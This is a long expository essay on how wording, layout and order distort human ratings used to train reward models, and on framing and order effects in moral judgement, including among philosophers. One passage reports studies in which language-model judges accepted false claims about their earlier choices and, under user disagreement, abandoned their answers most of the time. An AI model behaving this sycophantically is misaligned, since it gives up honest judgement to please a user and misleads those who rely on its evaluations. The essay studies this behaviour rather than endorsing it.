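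Another objection is that better statistics could correct for the problem. For example, a Bradley-Terry model can estimate each rater's reliability separately and give less weight to erratic raters. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that the four categories need different remedies. Developers should discard non-attitudes, improve the questions that produce constructed preferences, repair the interface behind measurement artefacts and keep genuine preferences. They accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth learning from, but they worry that a noise model would treat this person the same as someone who has no preference or who was following the wording.

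They are right that reducing a rater's weight can't remove an error that all raters share. But their remedies depend on telling the categories apart, and in PRISM they did this largely by reading the prompts and asking what a person could plausibly care about. Repeated and reworded items would give developers firmer evidence for these distinctions. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of items would add about $250 to a $5,000 rating project.

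They concede that it is still unclear whether filtering or reweighting raters in this way produces a better reward model. We can't tell from the reward model trained only on "much better" choices, because its developers also tested it on "much better" choices. For a fair test, researchers would need to train one model on all the labels and another on the filtered ones, then test both on the same comparisons, including some that people found difficult.

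## Experiments that change how raters are asked

To measure how a question's wording affects raters, researchers have to ask it in at least two ways and compare the answers. Repeating it in the same words only measures how consistent each rater is. Comparing two existing datasets rarely works, because they usually differ in their raters, pay and items as well as their wording. If researchers recruit one pool of raters and randomly assign each person to a version of the task, the groups differ in other respects only by chance. Researchers can then use statistical tests to estimate how large a gap between the groups chance could plausibly produce. A larger gap is evidence that the version caused it.

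In the earlier notation, a rating is the sum of a value v, a shared shift f and a personal slip e. Random assignment can estimate how much f differs between two versions, but not f under either version alone, so it doesn't show which version comes closer to the truth. A version can also affect ratings without changing their average, if it makes some raters stricter and others more lenient.

### Five layouts for the same tweets

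In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned each of 917 raters in the United States to one of five layouts for labelling a set of 3,000 English-language tweets. All the raters read the same definitions and examples, then each judged up to 50 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, and a tweet could count as both. The researchers collected three ratings of every tweet in each layout.

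| Layout | Labelled hate speech | Labelled offensive |
|---|---|---|
| A: both categories on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| B: two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| C: two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| D: all tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| E: all tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

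Layout D produced a quarter more hate-speech labels than layout A, although the tweets and definitions were the same. In three of the four comparisons that reversed the order of the categories, raters applied a category less often when they judged it second. In the fourth, which compared offensive-language labels in layouts B and C, the shares were almost equal.

Kern and colleagues suggest several causes but can't separate them. Seeing both categories on one screen may have led raters to tick one box and move on, even when both applied, or to focus on how the categories differed. In layouts D and E, raters may have been tired or bored by the time they saw the same tweets again. Layout A always listed hate speech first, and Kern and colleagues regret not testing the reverse order. They suspect that layout A, which produced the fewest labels of both kinds, is the most common in practice because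 it takes the fewest clicks.

An earlier paper, *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2022), found a larger order effect. Raters labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. Offensive-language labels hardly changed, at 33.8% when that question came first and 35.4% when it came second. In layouts B and C, the most similar pair in the later experiment, order changed the hate-speech share by only 1.4 points, so the size of an order effect in one project is a poor guide to its size in the next. A follow-up, *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (2024), found that raters' judgements also changed with the order in which they saw the items.

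### What the classifiers learned

Kern and colleagues then used the labels to train classifiers based on BERT, a language model with about 110 million parameters. They trained separate classifiers on each layout's labels for 2,250 tweets, then tested every classifier on the other 750 tweets against each layout's labels. A classifier that had learned the peculiarities of its layout should do best on test labels from the same layout, but Kern and colleagues found no such advantage.

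The layouts did have some effect on the classifiers' predictions. Kern and colleagues measured agreement between the classifiers with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. On offensive language, classifiers trained on layouts B to E agreed closely with one another (0.86 to 0.90), but less closely with those trained on layout A (0.68 to 0.75). On hate speech, no layout stood out in this way.

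The most likely reason for the missing advantage is that the layouts mainly changed how readily raters applied a label, and had less effect on which tweets they thought were worst. Given one tweet that a rater labelled as hate speech and another that a rater did not, the classifiers scored the first higher 79% to 81% of the time, whichever layout they had learned from. They therefore ranked the tweets about equally well and probably differed mostly in their cutoff for calling a tweet hateful. The cutoff matters only for borderline tweets, on which raters are split. Suppose that 47% of raters call a tweet hateful under one layout and 53% do under another. A classifier using the second layout's cutoff would call the tweet hateful and match 53% of the second layout's labels, while one using the first layout's cutoff would call it not hateful and match 47%. Even a perfectly learned layout effect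 would gain only six percentage points on such a tweet, and nothing on the clear cases.

The source of the test labels made a more visible difference. Classifiers scored lower on offensive language when the test labels came from layout A, and lower with labels from D than with labels from E. A developer who had used only one layout would have attributed a low score to the classifier.

These were classifiers that labelled one tweet at a time, not reward models, and nobody trained a policy with them. The difference matters because extra strictness towards every item largely cancels out in a choice between two answers. The layout would harm a reward model trained on comparisons only if it favoured some answers over others, and the only evidence for that here is the unusual predictions from layout A.

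### Beliefs and reminders

Newer studies collect data more like what developers use for reward models. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), participants compared pairs of videos from a driving simulator, and their beliefs about the car's capabilities significantly affected which one they preferred. This may not be a framing effect, since whether a manoeuvre is safe depends partly on the driver's skill. But the recorded choices don't include the raters' beliefs, so a reward model trained on the choices alone could learn to favour manoeuvres that are sensible only for the driver the raters had in mind.

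*Activating the Annotator* (2026) compared 60 people who completed an extra step, meant to draw on their lived experience, with 44 who did not. Harm ratings averaged 3.12 with the step and 2.78 without it. Labels also varied more with the step, but that group supplied about 20 ratings per item against 15, and larger groups tend to show more variety. If the step worked by helping people use what they knew, the difference should be largest among raters with relevant experience. Their ratings were 0.28 points higher with the step, compared with 0.40 points for raters without such experience. The step may simply have made everybody more alert to harm. Whether that corrected a tendency to underrate harm or led people to overrate it depends on how harmful the items really were.

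A rater's state can also change while the task stays the same. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes auditing labels for distortions this causes, including any from the fatigue that Kern and colleagues suspected.

### Fitting raters to the formula

Training a reward model requires a formula that connects people's choices with hidden scores. If the formula describes people badly, developers can replace it or try to make people choose as it predicts. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried the second approach in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025, revised 2026).

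Their participants compared short paths taken by a delivery vehicle on a grid. They had all learned the scoring rules, which included losing one point per move, gaining one per coin and gaining 50 for reaching the goal. Two paths can be compared by partial return, which adds up the points along each path, or by regret, which counts the points lost by not taking the best route. Suppose one path goes three squares away from the goal and picks up a coin, while the other goes three squares towards the goal and finds none. They earn −2 and −3 points, so the detour is better by partial return. But the detour leaves the vehicle six squares further from the goal, which makes it five points worse overall, so the direct path is better by regret. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people judge by partial return when they learned from video comparisons, and most later work has done the same.

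Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested three interventions, each time randomly assigning people to a control group or to a version aimed at one formula, either partial return or regret. The first intervention displayed each path's partial return or regret beside it, without telling people to use the number. The second taught people to calculate it. The third changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", the partial return group saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the regret group saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

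| Intervention | People per group | Target formula | Choices moved towards the formula | Learned rewards compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | 39–42 | Partial return | Yes | Better |
| Displaying the number | 42–43 | Regret | Yes | Better |
| Teaching the formula | 10 | Partial return | Yes | Worse |
| Teaching the formula | 10 | Regret | Yes | Better |
| Teaching it, then switching to a new task | 10 | Partial return | Yes | Better |
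| Teaching it, then switching to a new task | 10 | Regret | No | Better |
| Changing the question | 9 | Partial return | Slightly | Better |
| Changing the question | 9 | Regret | Not significantly | Better |

"Better" in the last column means that the rewards learned from people's choices led to near-perfect driving more often than the rewards learned from the control group's choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues judged this from graphs, without a statistical test.

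The effect of the question was small and hard to predict. In a follow-up with tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random exit, one group was asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage choices that fit a third formula, based on how much a path improves the vehicle's prospects. The question instead moved people significantly towards regret. The significance tests also treat each choice as separate evidence, even though all the choices in each of the smaller groups came from nine or ten people. The driving study avoided this problem by averaging each participant's responses before testing them.

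Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say their interventions changed only how people expressed their preferences, not the underlying rewards. That is plausible on a grid where everybody has learned the same scoring rules. But "immediate outcomes" and "better decision-making" are different criteria, and somebody who favours the detour under one wording and the direct path under the other may be answering both correctly. The new wordings changed the question, so the interventions may have taught people to answer as the formula expects rather than removed a framing effect from the original question.

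A better fit with the formula is also weak evidence of better data. People whom Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught about partial return made choices that matched the formula more closely, but the rewards learned from those choices were worse than the control group's. The researchers attribute this to a limit on what can be learned from such choices. For example, the two paths in a pair have the same length, so adding a point to every move would not change the comparison, but it could make a vehicle in training less likely to finish. The researchers could detect the failure only because they knew the true scoring rules. Developers who collect preferences between chatbot answers have no such rules to check against, so they could mistake a better fit for progress.

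One result also supported changing the formula instead of training people to follow it. When people moved to a new task, the regret formula fitted the control group's choices better than the partial return formula fitted the choices of people trained in partial return. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that developers may still want people to follow a particular formula because it makes the algorithm simpler or needs less data. Those are engineering conveniences, and they give no reason to think that the resulting choices express people's values better. For now the issue matters little for chatbots, because most training treats an answer as a single step, where these formulas make the same predictions.

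### When raters defend an answer they did not choose

Wu, who trained reward models on corrupted labels, also tested whether raters notice when their choice is switched. Fifty participants each compared 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. After some choices, they saw a single answer, labelled as the one they had chosen, and were asked to justify it. On four trials per person, it was the answer they had rejected. Psychologists call the failure to notice such a switch "choice blindness". In the first demonstration, which used photographs of faces, people noticed only 13% of the switches as they happened.

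Wu's participants objected to 18 of the 200 switches, leaving 91% undetected. One participant chose an answer explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised its replacement, which described Lucifer as a planet, as specific and accurate.

But the switch hadn't always worked when participants stayed silent. In 69 cases (34.5%), the justification described the answer the participant had originally chosen. Another 71 justifications were too vague to match to either answer, and only 42 (21%) clearly drew on the substitute. Nine people who never objected during the task described the switch in a questionnaire afterwards. Language models did most of this classification, although Wu checked the first round by hand.

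The switch made no label wrong, because participants had already clicked on their preferred answer, and an ordinary rating project would have recorded that click. Wu argues that people who notice the switch but don't object still produce a corrupted training signal. That would be true if training used their justifications or if the second page overwrote their first choice, but neither happens in standard preference training. The 91% is therefore not a label error rate and can't be compared with the share of labels Wu swapped in the training experiment.

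The experiment shows that many people held their choice only weakly moments after making it, as one would expect if they had little reason to prefer either answer. Participants agreed with the dataset's own labels only 56.1% of the time, and Wu excluded pairs for similarity only if the two texts were nearly identical. Weakly held choices might still affect later labels, since earlier research on faces found that a switched choice influenced what people chose afterwards. Wu did not ask participants to judge the same pairs again.

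Fifteen language models that Wu tested as judges seemed more resistant. Each model chose an answer and gave its reasons, and was then calmly told that it had made the opposite choice. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33.0%. However, the models had an easier task than the people because their first reply was still in the conversation. When that reply contained only the choice and no reasons, four models accepted the claim significantly more often, with DeepSeek-R1 rising from 1.5% to 51.7%, while six still rejected it almost every time.

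Open disagreement swayed the models much more than the false claim did. When the message described the choice correctly but called the other answer much better and asked the model to reconsider, the typical model gave way 91.4% of the time. Replacing people with model judges would therefore trade people's weak memory for models' strong tendency to comply, at least when the judge takes part in a conversation. A judge that scores each pair once and receives no reply would not face this pressure.

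Wu also reports that models accepted the false claim more readily when their first preference was weak, and infers that close calls are the most vulnerable. But Wu counted a preference as weak whenever it differed from the human label, and a strong preference can also differ from that label.

### Scoring answers or choosing between them

People can judge two answers differently when they see them together rather than separately. A reader may miss a wrong date for a battle in a single answer, but has a reason to check it when the other answer gives a different date. Side-by-side display can also exaggerate trivial differences, an effect called distinction bias, which Kern and colleagues suspected in layout A.

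*Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared scoring answers individually with scoring them side by side, using the same scale from 1 to 7. The two arrangements gave inconsistent rankings on 58% of 500 comparisons. Random rankings without ties would be inconsistent about 50% of the time, so many of the inconsistencies are probably ties in one arrangement that had a winner in the other. Some may reflect ordinary disagreement between raters. The paper attributes the result to raters attending to different qualities in each arrangement, which would make this a case of constructed preference. Since the scale was the same, the difference between scoring and choosing can't be the whole explanation.

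Whether raters should score answers individually or compare them side by side depends on the use. Most chatbot users see one answer at a time, so individual scores are closer to their experience. Best-of-N sampling has to pick one answer from several, so the developer may need the small differences that people notice only side by side.

### Remedies in task design

The simplest precaution is to randomise the order of the items and the position of the answers, which turns some shared errors into random ones but increases disagreement between raters. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, one rater noticed that they scored texts lower after a run of highly subjective ones. Each rater had seen the texts in a different random order, which the paper suggests may explain part of the difference between their scores. When each item has only one label, as in most of the InstructGPT data,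 these errors cannot be averaged out.

Kern and colleagues recommend varying the layout as well, partly so that test labels don't all come from one design. They found no layout clearly better than the rest. The average label from a mixture of layouts would still depend on which ones were included.

Showing raters some items again in a different layout would reveal how the layout affects each person, including effects that cancel out in a group average. Raters may remember their first answer, though, so a fair comparison also needs people who see the same layout twice.

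A "no preference" option lets people avoid inventing a choice, but the reward model then needs a way to learn from it. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, extend the Bradley-Terry model to graded answers by placing cut-offs along the gap s between the two scores. With the nearest cut-offs at −c and c, the chance of the middle grade is

P(no preference) = σ(c − s) − σ(−c − s)

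where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)). If c is 0.5, raters should choose the middle grade about 24% of the time when the scores are equal and 5% when they are three points apart. Earlier methods relied on margins or weights that developers set by hand, while this one learns the cut-offs from the data. Afsharrad and colleagues report that it did as well as those methods or better on several benchmarks. On new pairs it came within one grade of the rater's answer about 85% of the time.

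However, their middle grade covers both "approximately equal" and "unsure", which should be treated differently. If a layperson can't tell which of two answers about drug doses is safe, recording "no preference" trains the reward model to score them about equally. Separate buttons for "equally good" and "can't judge" would avoid this. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues offered a "can't tell" option and left those responses out of the analysis.

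Known-answer checks are meant to catch careless raters. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, tested two kinds on 90 people comparing pairs of answers. The first kind gave an explicit instruction, such as to select the first option. The second looked like an ordinary comparison but had a clear winner. Raters who passed all their checks were more accurate on the remaining pairs than those who failed at least one, and the gap was larger with the second kind. Explicit instructions are easy to recognise, so a rater who pays attention only to those items will still pass.

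Liu, Cai and colleagues also analysed bonuses that depend on the checks. A rater who is well above the pass mark can save effort by working less carefully, so raters move closer to the mark as the test becomes more precise. In their model, the uncertainty about who passes shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of checks. Going from 25 checks to 100 would reduce it by a factor of about 2.4, far less than if raters' effort stayed the same.

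To find realistic checks, they propose using a reward model to select the pairs it is most certain about, possibly followed by expert review. They tried this with a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model. On most of six datasets, when they took the tenth of pairs the model was most certain about, it agreed with the human label on more than 90% of them. But an older Skywork model of the same size preferred polished wrong answers on the hard items of RM-Bench. If a reward model with that bias selected the checks and no expert caught the errors, raters who shared the bias would pass, and careful raters who chose the plain but correct answer could lose their bonus.

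## Framing and order effects in moral judgement

The best-known framing effect in moral psychology comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1981). In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, they asked students at two North American universities to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Another 155 students chose between the same options described in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would.

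If 200 of the 600 survive, 400 die, so both groups faced the same choice. But 72% of the students who read about lives saved picked the certain option, compared with 22% of those who read about deaths.

Tversky and Kahneman explained this with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional life counts for less than the one before. The word "saved" suggests comparing the outcome with everybody dying, and the word "die" suggests comparing it with nobody dying. Suppose, for illustration, that the size of a gain or loss is the square root of the number of lives. Saving 200 people for certain is worth 14.1 and a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth 8.2, so the certain option looks better. When people count deaths instead, 400 certain deaths weigh −20 and a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths weighs −16.3, so the gamble looks better.

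### Replications and rewordings

The framing effect is real, but probably smaller than in the original experiment. *Investigating variation in replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) repeated the disease problem and other classic experiments with 6,344 people in 36 samples, some in laboratories and some online. The framing effect appeared again, and it hardly depended on where or how the researchers collected the data. *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (Gaines, 2025) reports that the effect was roughly half to two-thirds of its original size.

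Gaines himself failed to reproduce it. In autumn 2020 he asked 1,000 Americans to choose between two ways of relaxing their state's coronavirus rules, with the same numbers and probabilities as the original. The certain option was only about five percentage points more popular when he described it in terms of lives saved, a gap that could easily be chance. Gaines had thought that a real pandemic might make people choose more carefully. However, the gap was about 20 points among those who knew somebody who had died of COVID, and about six among those who didn't. These groups were too small for the results to be conclusive, but they don't support the idea that taking the problem seriously makes people less susceptible to framing.

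His wording may have helped respondents see through the framing. The "saved" version referred to saving "200 of those 600 people", which is a reminder of the other 400. Gaines doubts that this was the main cause, because his results differed most from the original under the "deaths" wording. He also compared his estimate with 11 others from 2020. None was as large as the 1981 effect, but most were at least as large as the one Klein and colleagues found, so his result is unusual.

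Another objection is that the two descriptions don't mean the same thing. The psychologist David Mandel has argued that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". The certain option would then be better in the first version than in the second, and it would be sensible to choose differently. Joe and Leif (2013), in *Exactly*, reran the problem with "exactly" added and still found the effect.

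The descriptions also leave out different facts, since one mentions only the survivors and the other only the dead. In *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, DeKay and Dou (2024) tested 81 variants on 906 people online and 521 students. They report that the usual pattern can grow, vanish or reverse depending on whether each option comes with positive information, negative information or both. For example, "400 people will not be saved" uses the word "saved" but draws attention to the dead. FORRT's replication database records that DeKay obtained the same results in 2026 with 1,697 people, 477 of whom chose between fully described options. A framing effect remained even when the descriptions were complete and matched, so missing information explains only part of the effect.

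### What separate groups can show

Each student in the original experiment saw only one version, so nobody knows which of them would have answered differently under the other. The percentages still put limits on how many would have. There are four kinds of person: those who would choose the certain option under both wordings, those who would gamble under both, those who would switch in the usual direction, and those who would switch in the opposite direction. Very different mixtures of these people produce the same results:

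| How the person would choose | Fewest people changing | Most people changing |
|---|---|---|
| Certain option under both wordings | 22% | 0% |
| Certain when "saved", gamble when "die" | 50% | 72% |
| Gamble when "saved", certain when "die" | 0% | 22% |
| Gamble under both wordings | 28% | 6% |
| Total who would change | 50% | 94% |

In both columns, 72% choose the certain option under "saved" and 22% under "die". In general, if shares a and b choose an option under the two wordings, the share of people whose answer would change lies between

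|a − b| and min(a + b, 2 − a − b)

where "min" means the smaller of the two. With 60% and 50% the range is 10% to 90%. A ten-point gap could thus mean that nine people in ten have stable opinions, or that one in ten does. Both calculations treat the percentages as exact, and chance differences between the groups widen the range further.

*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) criticises an earlier analysis that concluded that about 80% of people's moral intuitions don't change with the frame. The analysis based that figure on the difference between groups, treating it as an estimate of the share of people whose intuitions change when it is only a lower limit.

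The upper limit also needs care, because it can include people who would often change their answer even if the wording stayed the same, as raters answering at random would.

### Asking the same people under both frames

To find out whose judgement changes, researchers can give each person both versions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) did this for four types of moral framing effect in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, arguing that separate groups can't show how far framing effects extend. They conclude that their results strengthen the case against the reliability of some, but not all, moral judgements.

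McDonald and colleagues found 19 articles on moral framing effects in which the same people saw both frames, compared with 86 that used separate groups. Studies of the first kind were therefore scarce but did exist, although one paper describes all earlier work as having used separate groups.

People who see both frames may remember their first answer, as raters may. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) encountered this problem in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*. Each participant saw two problems in random order, one about a disease and one about a nuclear accident. One was framed as lives saved and the other as deaths. Answers to the second problem shifted toward those typical of the frame participants had seen first. A person who has just picked the certain option to save lives may pick it again to be consistent, even though the word "die"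 would otherwise have led them to gamble. Showing the same people both frames can therefore hide some of the framing effect, while careless mistakes can exaggerate it.

Psychologists usually express the size of an effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. McDonald and colleagues calculated an average d of 0.50 for studies with separate groups and 0.67 for studies that showed the same people both frames, but they warn against comparing the two numbers. In the second kind of study, d is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes, which is often smaller than the standard deviation of the answers. If people's answers under the two frames correlate at 0.7, a shift that gives a d of 0.50 by the first method gives 0.65 by the second, so the two averages may well reflect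 shifts of the same size.

### Order effects in trolley cases

Philosophers have argued for decades about two imaginary accidents. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large or heavily laden person in front of it. In both cases, one person dies and five are saved, but most people judge pushing the person to be much worse than diverting the trolley.

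Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) found that people judged the same moral scenarios differently depending on the wording and the order in which they read them. According to McDonald and colleagues' summary, more people agreed to act when the researchers described the options in terms of saving rather than killing, even though both wordings made it clear that five people would live and one would die.

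Order affects judgements of some cases more than others. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked 1,418 people with graduate degrees to rate two cases each on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Everyone rated the switch case, half also rated a push like the one on the footbridge, and the other half also rated a version in which pulling a lever drops the victim through a trapdoor.

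| Case | Average rating when first | Average rating when second | Size of order effect (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |
| Trapdoor | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |

People rated the push as clearly bad whether they read about it first or later. On average, they rated the switch as mildly good when they read about it first and mildly bad when they had just read about one of the other cases. Some disapproval of the push apparently carries over to the switch, but little approval of the switch carries over to the push.

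Order affects whether people see a moral difference between the cases. The switch and the push got the same rating from 24% of participants when the switch came first and from 45% when the push came first. For the trapdoor and the switch, the figures were 46% and 70%. This is a problem for any argument that starts from the observation that people judge the two cases differently, because how many do depends on which case they read first.

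### Professional philosophers

When Schwitzgebel and Cushman first tested philosophers in 2012, their judgements shifted with the order of the cases as much as other people's did. This happened even though philosophers know these cases well and have practice in spotting irrelevant differences. The study used trolley problems and cases of moral luck, such as two equally drunk drivers of whom only one kills somebody. It also used cases that contrast doing harm with allowing it, such as snatching a life preserver from a drowning person and failing to offer one's own.

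Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 experiment had 1,418 participants. Of these, 497 had a graduate degree in philosophy, nearly always a PhD, and the other 921 had graduate degrees in other fields. To give expertise a good chance to help, Schwitzgebel and Cushman chose scenarios that many philosophers would recognise, hoping the philosophers would anticipate the next case or the alternative wording.

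They also told a randomly chosen half of the participants to reflect before answering. These participants had to wait at least 15 seconds and were told to consider arguments on both sides, variants of the scenario and other ways of describing it. Their median time on the first trolley case was 98 seconds, compared with 49 seconds for the other participants.

Neither philosophical training nor reflection measurably reduced the order effects on the trolley cases. The experiment was large enough that it would very probably have detected even a small difference between philosophers and other participants. Reflection did lead more people to distinguish between the two cases, as only 39% of the reflection group gave both the same rating, compared with 54% of the others. But the order in which people read the cases influenced both groups about equally.

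The disease and nuclear problems produced large framing effects in both philosophers and other academics. On the problem each person saw first, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the outcomes were described as deaths, and 32% did when they were described as lives saved. For other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%. The gap was 47 points for philosophers and 40 for other academics, a difference small enough to be due to chance. By the limits above, between 47% and 89% of philosophers would have changed their answers with the wording.

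Being better informed made no clear difference among the philosophers either. Of the philosophers, 77% said they already knew the trolley problem and the related principles, 40% said they had held a stable opinion on them before the experiment, and 20% claimed expertise. None of these groups showed smaller order effects than the remaining philosophers. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two trolley cases equally when the switch came first and 56% when it came second, compared with 42% and 52% for all other philosophers. We can't conclude from this that ethicists are more prone to order effects, because only about 100 took part and Schwitzgebel and Cushman made many such comparisons. The participants also volunteered by answering an email and assessed their own expertise. Even so, anyone who thinks experts are exempt from these effects would have to explain why claiming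 expertise on this very problem made no difference.

The evidence that order also changes the principles people accept is weaker. According to the doctrine of double effect, killing one person as a means of saving others is worse than killing one as a side effect of saving them, which would explain why pushing is worse than switching. In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing the switch first and 46% after seeing the push first, as if they had adjusted the principle to fit the judgements they had just made. The 2015 study found almost no difference, at 59% and 62%. But it differed from the earlier study in several ways, and only 66 of its philosophers answered under closely similar conditions without already knowing about such research, so it can't rule out an effect as large as the one found in 2012.

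Another result did suggest that cases influence principles. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked whether harming somebody in a personal, face-to-face way to help others is morally better or worse than doing it less personally. Of the philosophers who had read about the trapdoor, 32% said that personal harm is better, compared with 22% of those who had read about the push. Non-philosophers showed no clear effect. This may be because philosophers care more about keeping their principles consistent with their judgements, so that a change in a judgement is more likely to change their principles too.

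### Five framing effects in moral philosophers and laypeople

Philosophers might resist other effects better than those found in trolley and disease problems. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann compared moral philosophers with laypeople on five effects in a preregistered experiment. They gave each participant five scenarios, each worded to either raise or lower agreement with a moral claim.

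In the Focus scenario, a man on a pier sees a shark heading for five swimmers. He can save them by making loud noises, but the noise would draw the shark towards a fisherman, who would die. Some participants read that the man should make the noises, "which will result in the five swimmers being saved". For others, the sentence ended with the fisherman being killed. Of the other scenarios, Prospect adapted the disease problem, and Accounting adapted mental accounting, in which people treat the same cost differently depending on the category they put it in. Perspective drew on a difference between judging one's own acts and judging other people's, and Decoy on the addition of an irrelevant option that makes another look better.

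| Scenario | Laypeople | Moral philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | Significant | Not significant |
| Prospect | Significant | Significant |
| Accounting | Significant only by a weaker test | Significant only by a weaker test |
| Perspective | Not significant | Not significant |
| Decoy | Significant only by a weaker test | Significant only by a weaker test |

With all five scenarios combined, framing affected both laypeople and philosophers. The effect was somewhat larger in laypeople, but the difference was not statistically significant. Expertise seemed to help most in the shark case, where the choice between "saved" and "killed" changed laypeople's judgements but had no significant effect on philosophers'.

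Horvath and Wiegmann call the philosophers' advantage genuine, but their data don't support so strong a claim. An effect can be significant in one group and not in another even though the groups hardly differ. For example, if the effect is 2.4 times its standard error in laypeople and 1.2 times its standard error in philosophers, and the standard errors are equal, the difference between the groups is only about 0.85 times its own standard error. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. In a discussion of the results, one of the two accepted that the shark result would no longer be significant after correcting for multiple tests, while the philosophers' result on Prospect would be, but still expected the philosophers' advantage to hold up in a new experiment.

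A reader suggested that the word "killed" might lead laypeople to imagine a man who wants the fisherman dead, in which case they were responding to a difference in intention. Horvath and Wiegmann replied that nothing in the story suggests such an intention. If laypeople inferred one, they would have misunderstood the case, and philosophers would still have the advantage of reading it correctly.

However the shark case is interpreted, the pattern is hard to predict. Philosophers had good reason to recognise the disease problem, yet it produced the largest framing effect in the experiment. Horvath and Wiegmann conclude that experts might resist particular effects better than laypeople, but that only experiments can show which ones.

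### The size of a typical effect

The most comprehensive estimate comes from McDonald and colleagues, who combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. Each experiment described a moral choice in both positive terms, such as lives saved, and negative terms, such as lives lost. When separate groups saw each frame, the average effect was d = 0.50. This corresponds to about 61% of people choosing an option under one frame and 39% under the other, if the frames shift choices equally in opposite directions from an even split. By the same conversion, the original 72% and 22% give a d of about 1.2.

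Published experiments probably overstate the effect, because journals are more likely to accept striking results than dull ones. A small experiment needs a large effect to reach statistical significance, so if dull results stay unpublished, the published small studies will show larger effects than the big ones. McDonald and colleagues found this pattern, along with a suspicious number of results close to the threshold for significance, which can happen when researchers try several analyses and report the one that gives a significant result.

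To correct for this, they used a method that adds imaginary studies until the small ones are spread symmetrically around the average. Adding 93 such studies lowered the average d from 0.50 to 0.22, or roughly 55% against 45%. The corrected figure is also uncertain, because the method assumes that small studies show large effects because other small studies are missing, whereas researchers might also have run small studies where they had reason to expect a large effect. The experiments' results varied far more than chance would explain, so no single average describes them all.

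The average is also weaker evidence about moral judgement in general than it might seem. Of the 243 results that McDonald and colleagues sorted by scenario, 116 came from the original disease problem and 91 from close variants of it, together about 85%. The original problem gave an average d of 0.55, and everything else, including the variants, gave 0.46. Participants in the disease problem are also asked which programme they favour, not which is morally right. McDonald and colleagues count the answers as moral judgements because other people's lives are at stake, which is reasonable, but an experiment on whether lying is wrong might give a different result. They found no significant difference between scenarios with and without a risk to life (0.51 and 0.43), though only 25 results came from scenarios without one.

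Klein and colleagues also repeated two experiments that support the view that the text of a question affects answers on topics other than epidemics. In a survey from 1941, 62% of Americans said that their country should not allow speeches against democracy, but only 46% said that it should forbid them. Klein and colleagues found an even larger effect. They also reproduced an order effect from 1950, in which Americans were more willing to admit communist reporters if they had first answered whether communist countries should admit American ones, though the newer version asked about North Korea. It is debatable whether this order effect is a distortion, since the first question reminds people of fairness between countries, which they may think they ought to take into account.

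The evidence is weaker for influences from outside the question. Klein and colleagues found no sign that a glimpse of the American flag makes people more conservative, or that a faint picture of banknotes makes them more supportive of the social system. McDonald and colleagues cite a 2015 meta-analysis by Landy and Goodwin, which found that things like bad smells affect moral judgement less than many psychologists claim. One experiment had reported that the smell of a cleaning product influenced philosophers and other people in opposite directions, but those differences could have arisen by chance if the smell had no effect.

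Some reported effects of presentation have also failed to replicate. An earlier study reported that philosophers judge an act differently when they imagine doing it themselves, again in the opposite direction from laypeople. Horvath and Wiegmann tested this with their Perspective scenario and found no effect in either group. They also mention another failed replication.

Nearly all of this research concerns judgements about whether an act is right or which option to choose. Framing may have less effect when people judge whether a feature of a case matters morally, such as a death being a means to an end. Andow (2018), in *Are intuitions about moral relevance susceptible to framing effects?*, examined such judgements in a series of experiments. Andow thinks the results shift the burden of proof onto anyone who claims that framing distorts these judgements as it distorts verdicts about acts,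 though they do not show that the judgements are immune to framing.

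## Whether framing effects make moral intuitions unreliable

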